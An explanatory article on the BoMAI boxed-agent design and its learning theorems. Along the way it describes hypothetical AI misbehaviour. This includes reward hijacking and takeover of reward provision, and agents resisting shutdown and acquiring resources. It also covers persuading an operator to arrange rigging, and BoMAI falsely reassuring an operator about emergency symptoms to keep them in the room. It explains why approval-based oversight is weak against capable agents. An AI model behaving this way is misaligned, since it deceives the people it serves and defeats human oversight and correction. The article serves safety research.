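# Boxed AI Agents and the BoMAI Design

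## What is a boxed agent, and why make it indifferent to the world outside?

A boxed agent is an AI system sealed off from the outside world and built so that nothing out there can affect the rewards it works for. The fullest design of this kind is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter first described it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, and extended it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room (the box) with one person, the operator, who reads the text on its screen, types replies and enters rewards.

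A program that learns to collect reward might, if it became capable enough, get more reward by taking control of it than by doing the work it was meant for. That could involve taking power from people. Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI to have no reason to do this, and proved that the design succeeds under certain assumptions.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and tries to find the actions that bring the most reward. Dog training is similar, with the dog as the agent and treats as the reward. The dog's policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given what has happened so far. An episode is one training session with a set number of commands.

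Real dogs plan further ahead than the next treat. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen remarked that a dog has to be in the same room as its owner to earn anything, so it may well learn to go there first. He added that in theory one could probably train a myopic dog. BoMAI is myopic in that it chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode, like a dog that works for tonight's treats and does nothing tonight to earn tomorrow's.

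Cohen and colleagues begin their first paper by listing three steps for making a general-purpose machine with reinforcement learning: build a reward signal that expresses how satisfied people are with the agent, design an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward, and ensure that doing the task brings more reward than the agent could get in any other way. Engineers can work on the first two steps, but the third is a claim about everything the agent could do, and a strong enough agent can make that claim false.

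### World-models and AIXI

To choose well, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to. A world-model is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, based on past events and the agent's action. A Bayesian agent holds many world-models and gives each an initial weight, called its prior probability. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model had assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

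Suppose a dog thinks two models are equally likely. In the first, sitting on command brings a treat nine times in ten. In the second, treats come half the time whatever the dog does. If the dog sits on command and gets a treat, the probability of the first model rises from 50 per cent to 64 per cent. After five treats in a row for sitting, it reaches 95 per cent.

AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Hutter, follows this procedure with unlimited computing power. Its world-models are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. Each extra bit of program length halves a model's starting weight, so simpler explanations are favored at first. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward over its planning horizon, assuming it chooses optimally from then on. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) write that it can learn any computable environment.

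No real computer can run AIXI, but it is useful because it describes a supremely capable reward maximiser exactly, which lets people work out what one would do. BoMAI is a modified AIXI and is also far too demanding to run as specified. Cohen and colleagues hope its safety features will carry over to practical systems once someone knows how to build those.

### Why a strong agent would seize its reward

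An AIXI-like agent with no box might get reward according to which key a person presses. One of its world-models is the hypothesis that reward follows the key presses on that computer. This hypothesis is true, so the evidence will probably come to favour it over the others. The agent then searches for the plan with the highest total reward. Doing the task well earns a lot as long as the person stays attentive and satisfied, but controlling the keyboard earns the maximum at every step. If some course of action would win and keep that control, the agent will find and follow it. Cohen and colleagues use the term "reward hijacking" for getting reward by seizing control of how it is given instead of by doing the task.

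Many writers call the same behaviour wireheading. The word comes from a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain, as Hibbard (2013) recounts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. Wireheading differs from the more familiar case in which a game-playing program exploits a bug to raise its score. In that case the reward signal measures what the designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading as interference with the measurement itself. It recommends better-specified rewards for the first problem, and for wireheading a system whose agent cannot come to control its reward signal. BoMAI takes the second approach.

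Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out the argument for AIXI-like agents in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before they arrive. The name does not refer to confinement. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a mechanism, and r the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the mechanism is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even assuming that the agent gets full reward if the mechanism doesn't exist. So the agent will use it once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. That threshold is two thirds when r is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r is 0.9. An agent that expects more reward without the mechanism may need to be surer that it has one, but if r is below 1, some level of confidence is enough.

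*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a small grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10<sup>16</sup>. The programmers put the tile there, so the demo illustrates the logic but doesn't show how easily an agent would find a shortcut in the real world.

An agent that has hijacked its reward may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike an addict slumped in a corner, their agent can still reason and still receives information from the world. They then let the environment alter the agent's code, which means that the agent can in effect die. Because its reward is fixed at the maximum, it can lose only its own continued operation. In the simplified case they examine, the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They offer this as an argument from a special case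 and do not call it a theorem.

Steve Omohundro (2008) had made a similar but more general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. Without special precautions, he argued, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. It needs no malice to resist being turned off, since it can't play good chess while it is off. The general idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means is now called instrumental convergence. Chief among these means is power, which Cohen and colleagues define as a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals.

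Critics have found the chess example absurd. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, objected in the blog post *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) that on this reasoning people should fear even simple chess algorithms. Cohen would agree that such programs are not a danger. For a program that has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on planet Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and my reward comes from its verdict", so the program would have no reason to take the second one seriously. The danger begins with agents whose work already requires a detailed model of the real world, including computers and people.

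### The premises, and the replies to them

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to state exactly what the argument assumes. They start with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will be the number on the paper, so from then on it will work to control what the camera reads.

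Six assumptions take the argument from there to disaster. Cohen restated them in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes knowing what information is worth.
3. It is unlikely to have a large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
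4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses cost it little.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first has drawn the most heated objection, which is that trained agents need not be trying to get reward at all. They might just have picked up habits that reward reinforced, much as people do not spend their lives maximising dopamine. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that meets one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each fifty times. To do well, it has to work out as it plays what earns reward in each game, and then pursue it. He also argues that many human drives are innate, so we can infer little about a pure reinforcement learner from people's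 indifference to dopamine. The video-game example does seem to show that a very general agent must be *able* to pursue reward deliberately. Cohen gives weaker support for the further claim that it would do so everywhere. He argues that an agent that found the strategy effective in one place would discover that it works elsewhere.

Cohen himself designed an exception to the second assumption. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which he wrote with Hutter, describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible world-models predicts. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from trying wireheading to learn how much reward it yields. The pessimistic agent would avoid it because one plausible model predicts almost no reward.

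A host of Hear This Idea challenged the third by suggesting that someone hold up the paper during training and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that a slightly longer hypothesis, "reward is what the camera sees unless the button is down", would fit the new data just as well. He conceded that enough such measures might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to look into it.

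The other host wondered why an agent that only cares about a number would conquer anything when it could tamper with its own memory. Cohen answered that if the agent sets a memory cell to the maximum and does nothing else, somebody shuts it down the next day. An agent that plans over a million years gains by raising its chance of uninterrupted reward from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, and it can always spend more energy on that. In an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as threats the agent would guard the camera against. People would then be competing with it for all the usable energy on Earth.

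The case for catastrophe depends on a long horizon and on the agent's actions being able to affect the source of its reward, and BoMAI removes both. Cohen writes that a short horizon casts serious doubt on the fourth assumption, since an experiment uses up a larger share of it. He adds that a sealed room makes it possible to avoid the fifth, because one can then argue theoretically that the agent is unable to interfere.

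### Keeping an agent in, or giving it no reason to get out

People have long proposed boxes for AI, and the word "box" covers two ideas. The first is confinement, which uses walls, guards and restricted channels to stop an agent that may have every reason to get out. The second is indifference, which means that the agent has nothing to gain outside the box.

Most of the early work was about confinement. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the best-known version, the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They turned to it because making superintelligent systems safe in general had proved harder than expected, but they found that even this narrow approach raised considerable difficulties. The main one is that people have to read the answers. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong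 warned that these people remain open to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on the oracle. He still thought oracles were "strictly safer than general AIs" and that many more layers of precaution could be added.

Bostrom returned to oracles in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, he considered two ways to constrain them: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it is trying to do. He also worried about problems that confinement would not solve. People could misuse an oracle that worked exactly as intended, and anyone able to build a good oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI.

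Confinement alone depends on how skilled the people confining an agent are relative to the agent, so it gets weaker as the agent improves. Cohen argues that having a person approve each of an agent's actions has a similar weakness. Any agent that meant to gain a great deal of power would already have to avoid looking suspicious, so requiring approval adds almost no protection against a very advanced one.

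BoMAI has walls too, but they do a different job. They are there to make a certain fact true, namely that nothing the agent does can reach the outside world and come back to affect its reward before the episode is over. Cohen and colleagues give the intuition in four steps:

- BoMAI selects actions only to maximise the reward of its current episode.
- It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and that ends the episode.
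- By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for the episode.
- So affecting the outside world in any particular way does nothing to increase the reward that BoMAI is maximising.

Suppose BoMAI could persuade its operator to leave and hire someone to rig the reward computer. The operator would have to open the door to leave, which would end the episode. Any tampering could then raise rewards only in later episodes, which have no bearing on BoMAI's current choice. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious, meaning it has no instrumental reason to affect the outside world. They argue that it would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient and knew how to hijack its reward.

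## How does BoMAI work?

BoMAI consists of a physical setup and an algorithm that runs on the computer inside it. The setup determines what can influence an episode's rewards. The algorithm learns to predict those rewards and looks for the actions that bring the most reward.

### The room and its door

BoMAI runs on a computer in the sealed room, which has one door. The computer has no connection to the outside, and engineers have checked its operating system by mathematical proof. At each timestep, BoMAI's action is to output text of limited length. The operator responds with a typed reply, which is BoMAI's observation, and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a fixed number, m, of these exchanges.

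While the door is shut, no information can leave the room, provided that the walls block it. To get out, the operator presses a button. The computer then fills in each remaining timestep of the episode with an empty reply and a reward of 0, and the door opens. If the door opened first, events outside could influence the rewards still to come. Because it opens last, every reward of the episode is recorded before any person or message leaves the room. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

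The operator is there to extend the range of tasks BoMAI can do. As Cohen and colleagues put it, "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". If a program can check the answers, it can also give the rewards, and the room needs no operator. But Cohen and colleagues knew of no way to write a program that would reward a good argument or a promising research agenda, so for such tasks a person has to read the text and judge it. The case for BoMAI's indifference to the outside world therefore doesn't depend on the operator being watchful or hard to fool.

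### Learning and planning

BoMAI's world-models can use the whole history of actions, replies and rewards, back to the first episode, to predict what comes next. After every timestep BoMAI updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, just as the dog did with its two models. If ν is a world-model and h is the history so far, then

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × P<sub>ν</sub>(h) ÷ Σ<sub>ρ</sub> w(ρ) × P<sub>ρ</sub>(h)

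Here w(ν) is the prior probability of ν, and P<sub>ν</sub>(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the replies and rewards in the history, given the actions. The denominator sums over all the world-models so that the new probabilities add up to one. The priors favour models that need little memory during an episode, which matters for safety but not for learning.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model and uses only that model to plan until the episode ends. AIXI averages over all its models, so the two methods can lead to different plans. Suppose one model has a probability of 50 per cent and predicts a total reward of 8 for plan X and 7 for plan Y. Two other models, with probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent, both predict 5 for X and 9 for Y. An agent that averages expects 6.5 from X and 8 from Y, so it chooses Y. BoMAI ignores the two less probable models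 and chooses X. This makes BoMAI a slightly cruder planner than AIXI, but anyone who wants to know what it is trying to do needs to consider only one model.

The plan itself is a policy, which covers every reply the operator might give. BoMAI can therefore adapt to the conversation even though its chosen model stays fixed. It follows whichever policy has the highest value V according to that model, where

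V = expected value of (r<sub>0</sub> + r<sub>1</sub> + … + r<sub>m−1</sub>)

and r<sub>0</sub> to r<sub>m−1</sub> are the rewards of the current episode. The sum stops there. If several policies share the highest value, BoMAI picks one of them arbitrarily.

BoMAI is short-sighted only about reward. It remembers all its earlier episodes and learns from them, so it may become very good at predicting how the operator will respond.

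### When the mentor takes over

An agent that always follows the plan that looks best may never discover a better one. For example, a dog that gets the occasional treat for lying down might never try sitting. Reinforcement learners therefore have to explore, which means trying actions other than the one that looks best in order to learn. In simple settings, programmers often let the agent try random actions, but Cohen and colleagues write that this fails in general environments.

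BoMAI leaves exploration to a second person, the mentor. Cohen offered prizes for criticism of an early draft in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked in the comments why BoMAI could not explore by itself. Cohen replied that an agent exploring out of curiosity would be insatiable, and would have to try killing everyone to make sure that this wasn't a strange cheat code. A person has enough sense not to try some experiments. The drawback is that BoMAI can learn only from what the mentor thinks of trying and from its own attempts to earn reward.

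Exploration takes up whole episodes. Before each one, BoMAI calculates the probability

p = min(1, η × IG)

and in effect tosses a coin with that bias. If the coin comes up "explore", the mentor chooses every action of the episode, and BoMAI watches and learns. Otherwise BoMAI follows its own best policy throughout. The constant η is a positive number that the designers set, and a larger one means more exploration. IG is the expected information gain, or how far BoMAI expects its beliefs to move if the mentor runs the next episode:

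IG = expected value of Σ w<sub>new</sub> × log(w<sub>new</sub> ÷ w<sub>old</sub>)

These beliefs cover both BoMAI's world-models and its hypotheses about the mentor's policy, and the sum runs over every pairing of a world-model with a hypothesis. BoMAI updates its beliefs about the world in every episode, but it can learn about the mentor only when the mentor is acting. The "expected value" is an average over all the ways the episode could go under BoMAI's beliefs, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

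The dog with its two equally likely models shows how the formula behaves. Suppose an episode is a single command, a mentor would certainly have the dog sit, and η is 2. One model predicts a treat with 90 per cent probability and the other with 50, so the dog expects a treat with 70 per cent probability. A treat would teach it 0.06 bits, and no treat would teach it 0.35 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is about 0.15 bits, which gives the mentor a 29 per cent chance of taking over. After five treats in a row, the dog is nearly sure that sitting usually brings a treat. It now expects to learn only 0.034 bits, and the mentor's chance of taking over drops to 7 per cent.

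Cohen and colleagues found this rule "surprisingly intricate" to design. The probability has to fall towards zero, or BoMAI would need its mentor forever. But BoMAI must also observe the mentor enough to eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor, and they prove that it does.

### One episode in numbers

In an episode of ten timesteps where good work earns a reward of 0.8 per timestep, BoMAI gets 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 if the operator stays to the end. If the operator opens the door after the sixth timestep, BoMAI gets 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, because the last four timesteps earn zero.

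Suppose the scheme to have someone rig the reward computer would work and raise every reward in later episodes to 1. The table compares the value of four plans to BoMAI with their value to an agent that also counted rewards from the next 100 episodes.

| Plan | Value to BoMAI | Value with the next 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten steps, no rigging | 8.0 | 808.0 |
| Work for six steps, then the operator leaves to arrange the rigging | 4.8 | 1,004.8 |
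| Work for ten steps, then the operator leaves to arrange the rigging | 8.0 | 1,008.0 |
| The same, but one step goes on persuasion and earns only 0.3 | 7.5 | 1,007.5 |

The far-sighted agent prefers every plan that includes the rigging to honest work. The rigging is worth nothing to BoMAI, which loses 3.2 if it sends the operator out early and 0.5 if its persuasion gets in the way of the task. The numbers in the middle column would be the same even if the rigging produced reward for a million episodes.

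The third plan ties with honest work because its persuasion doesn't reduce the reward, so BoMAI has no reason to prefer either one. Cohen and colleagues claim only that no particular effect on the outside world helps BoMAI get reward. There are presumably a great many ways to earn 8.0, so it seems unlikely that BoMAI would by chance pick an elaborate scheme to rig a computer.

The door rule also gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator in the room, since it loses all its remaining rewards when the door opens. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI would still say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the door. In an episode of ten steps, an honest answer at the first step could earn at most 1.0, while a false reassurance might keep the conversation going and earn 8.0.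 Cohen accepted that this limits BoMAI to work the operator can judge and reward without leaving. Dai was commenting on the draft, but the published design has the same door rule and so the same limit.

### The causal diagram

Cohen and colleagues also express the argument as a causal influence diagram, a drawing that shows an agent's incentives. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw the agent's decisions as rectangles, the utility it tries to maximise as octagons, and everything else as circles or rounded boxes. Dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

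One of their examples is a program designed to make a person fit by recommending how many calories to eat. Fitness also depends on physical activity, which the program can't observe directly, so it relies on a step counter. The program would do better if it could also set the person's activity, so Everitt and colleagues say it has an "intervention incentive" on activity. But in their diagram no arrow leads from the recommendation to activity, so the program can't influence activity.

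An agent can therefore have an intervention incentive on something it cannot influence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that by this definition a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. They proposed the narrower idea of a control incentive, which an agent has on a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to that variable and on to its utility. If either half is missing, the agent gains nothing by using its decision to control the variable.

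*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) renamed this an instrumental control incentive and applied the concept to a program that picks posts for a user to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program has an incentive to change them. The designers could instead reward the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts would still change the user's opinions, but those changes would no longer lead to any reward.

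BoMAI's door breaks a chain in much the same way. During an episode, arrows run from BoMAI's actions to the state of the room, and from there to the operator's replies and rewards. Arrows connect the room with the outside world only between episodes, when the operator can come and go. BoMAI has an incentive to control only the last of these three variables:

- **The outside world after the episode:** BoMAI's text can affect it through what the operator does on leaving, but it can't affect rewards that the operator has already given. BoMAI has no incentive to control it.
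- **The outside world before the episode:** It can affect the rewards, for instance if the operator slept badly, but BoMAI's present actions can't change the past. Again there is no incentive to control it.
- **The operator's state of mind during the episode:** BoMAI's text affects it, and it affects the rewards. The chain is complete, so BoMAI does have an incentive to influence the operator.

By the 2019 definition, BoMAI would have an intervention incentive on the world before the episode, because it would gain from a better-rested operator. This is presumably why Cohen and colleagues write that BoMAI has no "actionable" intervention incentive on the outside world. They add that the newer term is "control incentive." As for the operator, they say that any power BoMAI might seek stays within the box.

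The proofs behind the test cover a single decision, whereas BoMAI acts many times in an episode. This is less of a problem because BoMAI chooses a policy for the whole episode at the start, and one can treat that choice as a single decision.

A more important limit is that an agent can affect something without having an incentive to do so. The 2021 definition excludes side effects, even ones that every optimal policy would produce. If BoMAI writes a good research plan and the operator carries it out, the world will change, which is why somebody would want the plan. The diagram implies only that BoMAI doesn't choose its words to bring about such changes.

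The diagram also describes the real room, while BoMAI plans with a world-model it has learned. It will be indifferent to the outside world only if that model has the same break in it. Inspecting the model might not reveal whether it does because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the model need not contain anything people would recognise as a picture of the world. A sufficiently advanced agent would also work out that there is an outside world without observing it directly, so the design has to work even if BoMAI knows what is outside the room.

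### Why nobody can run it

No computer can run BoMAI as specified, partly because there are too many world-models. The theorems require the true environment to be among them, and that environment includes the operator, who has been influenced by the outside world before entering at the start of an episode. To ensure that the true environment is included, Cohen and colleagues suggest using all computable functions, of which there are infinitely many. BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world, along with many other worlds that might have existed instead.

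Planning is also infeasible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented on Cohen's post that the search takes about 2<sup>n</sup> evaluations of the model for an episode of n steps. With only two possible actions, ten steps allow 1,024 sequences and thirty steps allow more than a billion. BoMAI's actions are pieces of text, so it has far more than two to choose from. With just 1,000 possible messages, ten steps would allow 10<sup>30</sup> sequences.

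Christiano asked whether the result would be any smarter than a group of 2<sup>n</sup> people. He bet that it would not, because those people could carry out the same brute-force search among themselves and would probably think of something better. Cohen answered that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences instead of checking them all, or with a method not yet invented. He said people would have to check whether any such shortcut made the agent unsafe, but was content to leave that research for later. The published algorithm still uses the exhaustive search.

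Cohen and colleagues fully defined BoMAI, even though nobody can run it, so that they could prove theorems about it. The idea of "future AI" is too vague for that. They compare BoMAI to minimax, the rule that a player should choose the move with the best outcome against an opponent who always replies as well as possible. Following that rule exactly in chess would require examining every continuation to the end of the game. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, examines a tiny fraction of them and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. They think nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero without first having minimax. AIXI is a closer precedent, since Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation of it in 2011 that a computer can run.

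These examples make it plausible that an algorithm that is impossible to run can lead to a useful one, but they are weaker evidence that a safety property would survive the change. A program that approximates minimax will sometimes play a worse move and can lose a game because of it. An approximation of BoMAI, however, might do its tasks very well but no longer be indifferent to the outside world, which would be harder to notice and much more serious. Cohen and colleagues say that carrying the design over would take "proper analysis and justification".

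The room, the door rule and the practice of counting only the current episode's reward do not need unlimited computing power, so engineers could easily apply them to an ordinary learning program. The theorems would not automatically apply to such a program, because they concern an agent that considers every computable world and plans perfectly within the most probable one.

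## Does BoMAI learn to do its tasks as well as a person?

Under one large assumption, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as its mentor would. Cohen and colleagues show this with four theorems about learning. The theorems don't depend on the sealed room or on BoMAI's preference for models that need little memory, so they would also hold for the same algorithm running outside the room.

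### What the proofs take for granted

The Prior Support Assumption is that the true environment is among BoMAI's world-models, and the mentor's true policy is among its hypotheses about the mentor. The proofs need this because Bayes' rule only reweights hypotheses, so one that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however much evidence supports it.

If the hypotheses include all computable functions, the assumption means that a computer with a supply of random bits could in principle simulate the world, including the mentor. That is a fairly modest claim about physics. But the assumption would almost certainly be false for a practical learner with a limited set of hypotheses.

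The proofs also need BoMAI to start with a finite amount of uncertainty, measured by entropy:

Ent(w) = Σ w × log(1 ÷ w)

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit. Infinitely many hypotheses can also have a finite entropy if their weights shrink fast enough. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give an entropy of 2 bits. In their first paper, Cohen and colleagues left part of the prior over world-models open and required its entropy to be finite. In their second, they specified the whole prior and proved that its entropy is finite.

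### A limited amount to learn

Theorem 1, the Limited Exploration Theorem, is about p, the probability that the mentor takes over an episode. The expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite, even if there are infinitely many episodes.

The proof works like a budget. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so there is only so much for it to learn, and every episode in which it expects to learn something uses up part of the budget:

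- The mentor takes over with probability p, and BoMAI then expects to gain IG. Its expected gain from the episode as a whole is therefore at least p × IG.
- By the exploration rule, p is never more than η × IG. So IG is at least p ÷ η, and the expected gain is at least p² ÷ η.
- All the expected gains together cannot exceed Ent(w), because no hypothesis can rise above a probability of 1.

This limits the sum of p² to η × Ent(w), but only on average over everything BoMAI thinks might happen. The theorem has to hold in the real world. BoMAI gives the true environment and the mentor's true policy a joint prior of w(mentor) × w(truth), and since no term in the average is negative, the true pair can contribute no more than the whole. Dividing by its weight gives

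expected value of Σ p² ≤ η × Ent(w) ÷ (w(mentor) × w(truth))

The dog's two equally likely models have an entropy of 1 bit. If η is 2, the dog already knows the mentor's policy, and the true model has a prior of 0.5, the bound is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 4. If the dog sits every time and always gets a treat, the squares add up to about 0.27, so the bound can be quite loose.

For BoMAI the bound would be enormous. Suppose the truth and the mentor's policy each had a prior of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, roughly what AIXI would give a program as long as a 125-character sentence. Even if η × Ent(w) were only 1, the bound would be 2<sup>2000</sup>, or about 10<sup>602</sup>. A program that simulates a room, a person and the world the person came from would surely be much longer than 125 characters. BoMAI's prior depends on a model's memory and number of internal states instead of its length, but it also falls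 exponentially with both. The safety theorem requires a severe penalty on memory, which would probably make the truth's prior even lower.

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raised a version of this problem. The draft's prior penalised slow models, and an ordinary computer takes exponentially long to simulate quantum physics, so the true model might start with so little weight that BoMAI would never see enough evidence to favour it. Cohen agreed that this was bad in practice but said it didn't affect the theorems. The published prior penalises memory instead of time, but a tiny prior on the true model may still make learning take far longer, even though the theorems hold.

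### How often BoMAI needs its mentor

The finite sum of squares in Theorem 1 still allows BoMAI to need its mentor forever, though more and more rarely. If p is 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the squares add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentor episodes, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. It grows very slowly, reaching about 14 after a million episodes and 28 after a trillion.

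It does follow that the mentor's share of the episodes shrinks to zero. If the expected sum of squares is at most B, then by a standard inequality the expected number of mentor-run episodes among the first n is at most √(n × B). For the dog, that is at most 2,000 in the first million. With B at 10<sup>602</sup>, the formula gives no useful limit until there have been more than 10<sup>602</sup> episodes. Cohen and colleagues write that the exploration probability goes "rapidly to 0", which fairly describes the eventual trend but gives little indication of how long BoMAI would take to get there.

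The BoMAI paper suggests that one mentor could serve many copies of BoMAI. More realistically, people could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's work, though they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

### Accurate predictions about two policies

BoMAI's most probable world-model becomes accurate about what happens when the mentor acts (Theorem 2). With probability 1, the gap between the model's probability and the true probability goes to zero for every possible course of an episode under the mentor's policy.

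The proof starts by showing that the probability BoMAI gives to the true pair always stays above some positive number z. This holds because the reciprocal of that probability never rises in expectation from one episode to the next, and such a quantity settles at a finite value.

Suppose the model is wrong by at least ε about some course of events under the mentor's policy. BoMAI gives those events a probability of at least z × ε, and they would noticeably shift its beliefs if they happened. It therefore expects to learn something from a mentor episode, so p cannot be close to zero. If such errors recurred forever, the sum of squares would be infinite, which Theorem 1 rules out. Errors of that size must eventually stop.

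This can take a very long time. The proof guarantees that p is at least

η × ½ × z³ × ε × (1 − √(1 − ε))²

or 1 if that is smaller. With η at 1, z at 0.01 and an error of 0.1, the guaranteed probability of a mentor episode is about one in 7.6 billion. BoMAI doesn't know z either, so nobody can read off from a low exploration probability how accurate its model has become.

Theorem 3 is the same claim for BoMAI's own policy. The proof uses Hutter's 2009 result that predicting a sequence with the single most probable hypothesis eventually gives correct predictions, provided the truth had a prior above zero. As exploration fades, BoMAI follows its own policy in nearly every episode, so if it kept making mistakes about that policy, it would also get the overall sequence wrong.

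Neither theorem covers the results of actions that BoMAI and the mentor never take. BoMAI may predict the rewards for familiar actions accurately and still be wrong about the rewards for untried ones.

### At least the mentor's reward

Theorem 4, the Human-Level Intelligence Theorem, follows from Theorems 2 and 3. BoMAI chooses the policy that its model rates highest, so the model must rate it at least as high as the mentor's policy. By Theorems 2 and 3, both ratings approach the true values. If each rating is within 0.1 of the truth, BoMAI can fall short of the mentor by at most 0.2, and this limit shrinks to zero as the errors do. For any given margin, with probability 1, BoMAI does worse than the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

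For each episode, the theorem compares what BoMAI will earn with what the mentor would earn by taking over at the start of that episode, after the same history. If BoMAI had spent its first thousand episodes annoying the operator, the mentor would also have to work with an annoyed operator. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that BoMAI will do as well as a mentor who had been in charge from the beginning.

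### Why a person does the exploring

Matching the mentor is a modest goal, and some agents have a stronger guarantee. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter had described one such agent, Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq explores by itself, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so. BoMAI's exploration rule is modelled on Inq's, but the mentor controls the exploration.

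The reason for the change is a theorem by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They first show that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything, over and over. Suppose an agent has jumped off a roof ten times and never does it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh jump. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal in every computable environment. The same argument applies after any number of jumps.

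If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and over an unlimited number of attempts it falls to zero. The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the known agents of this kind, including Inq, try everything even if that assumption is false.

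The theorem holds for any event, so it covers the death of everyone in the building as well as the agent's destruction. The agent will sooner or later cause any such event unless it loses the means to. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that every mistake can be undone.

BoMAI leaves its experiments to a mentor, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's judgement. An agent learning to fly planes, for instance, should have a pilot as its mentor. Relying on a mentor also means that BoMAI may miss out on something good that the mentor never tries. Most people accept the same kind of uncertainty. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could be missing out on something wonderful.

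Cohen and Hutter also gave a mentor to the cautious agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They proved that this agent, too, eventually does at least as well as its mentor while consulting the mentor less and less.

### Does that amount to human-level intelligence?

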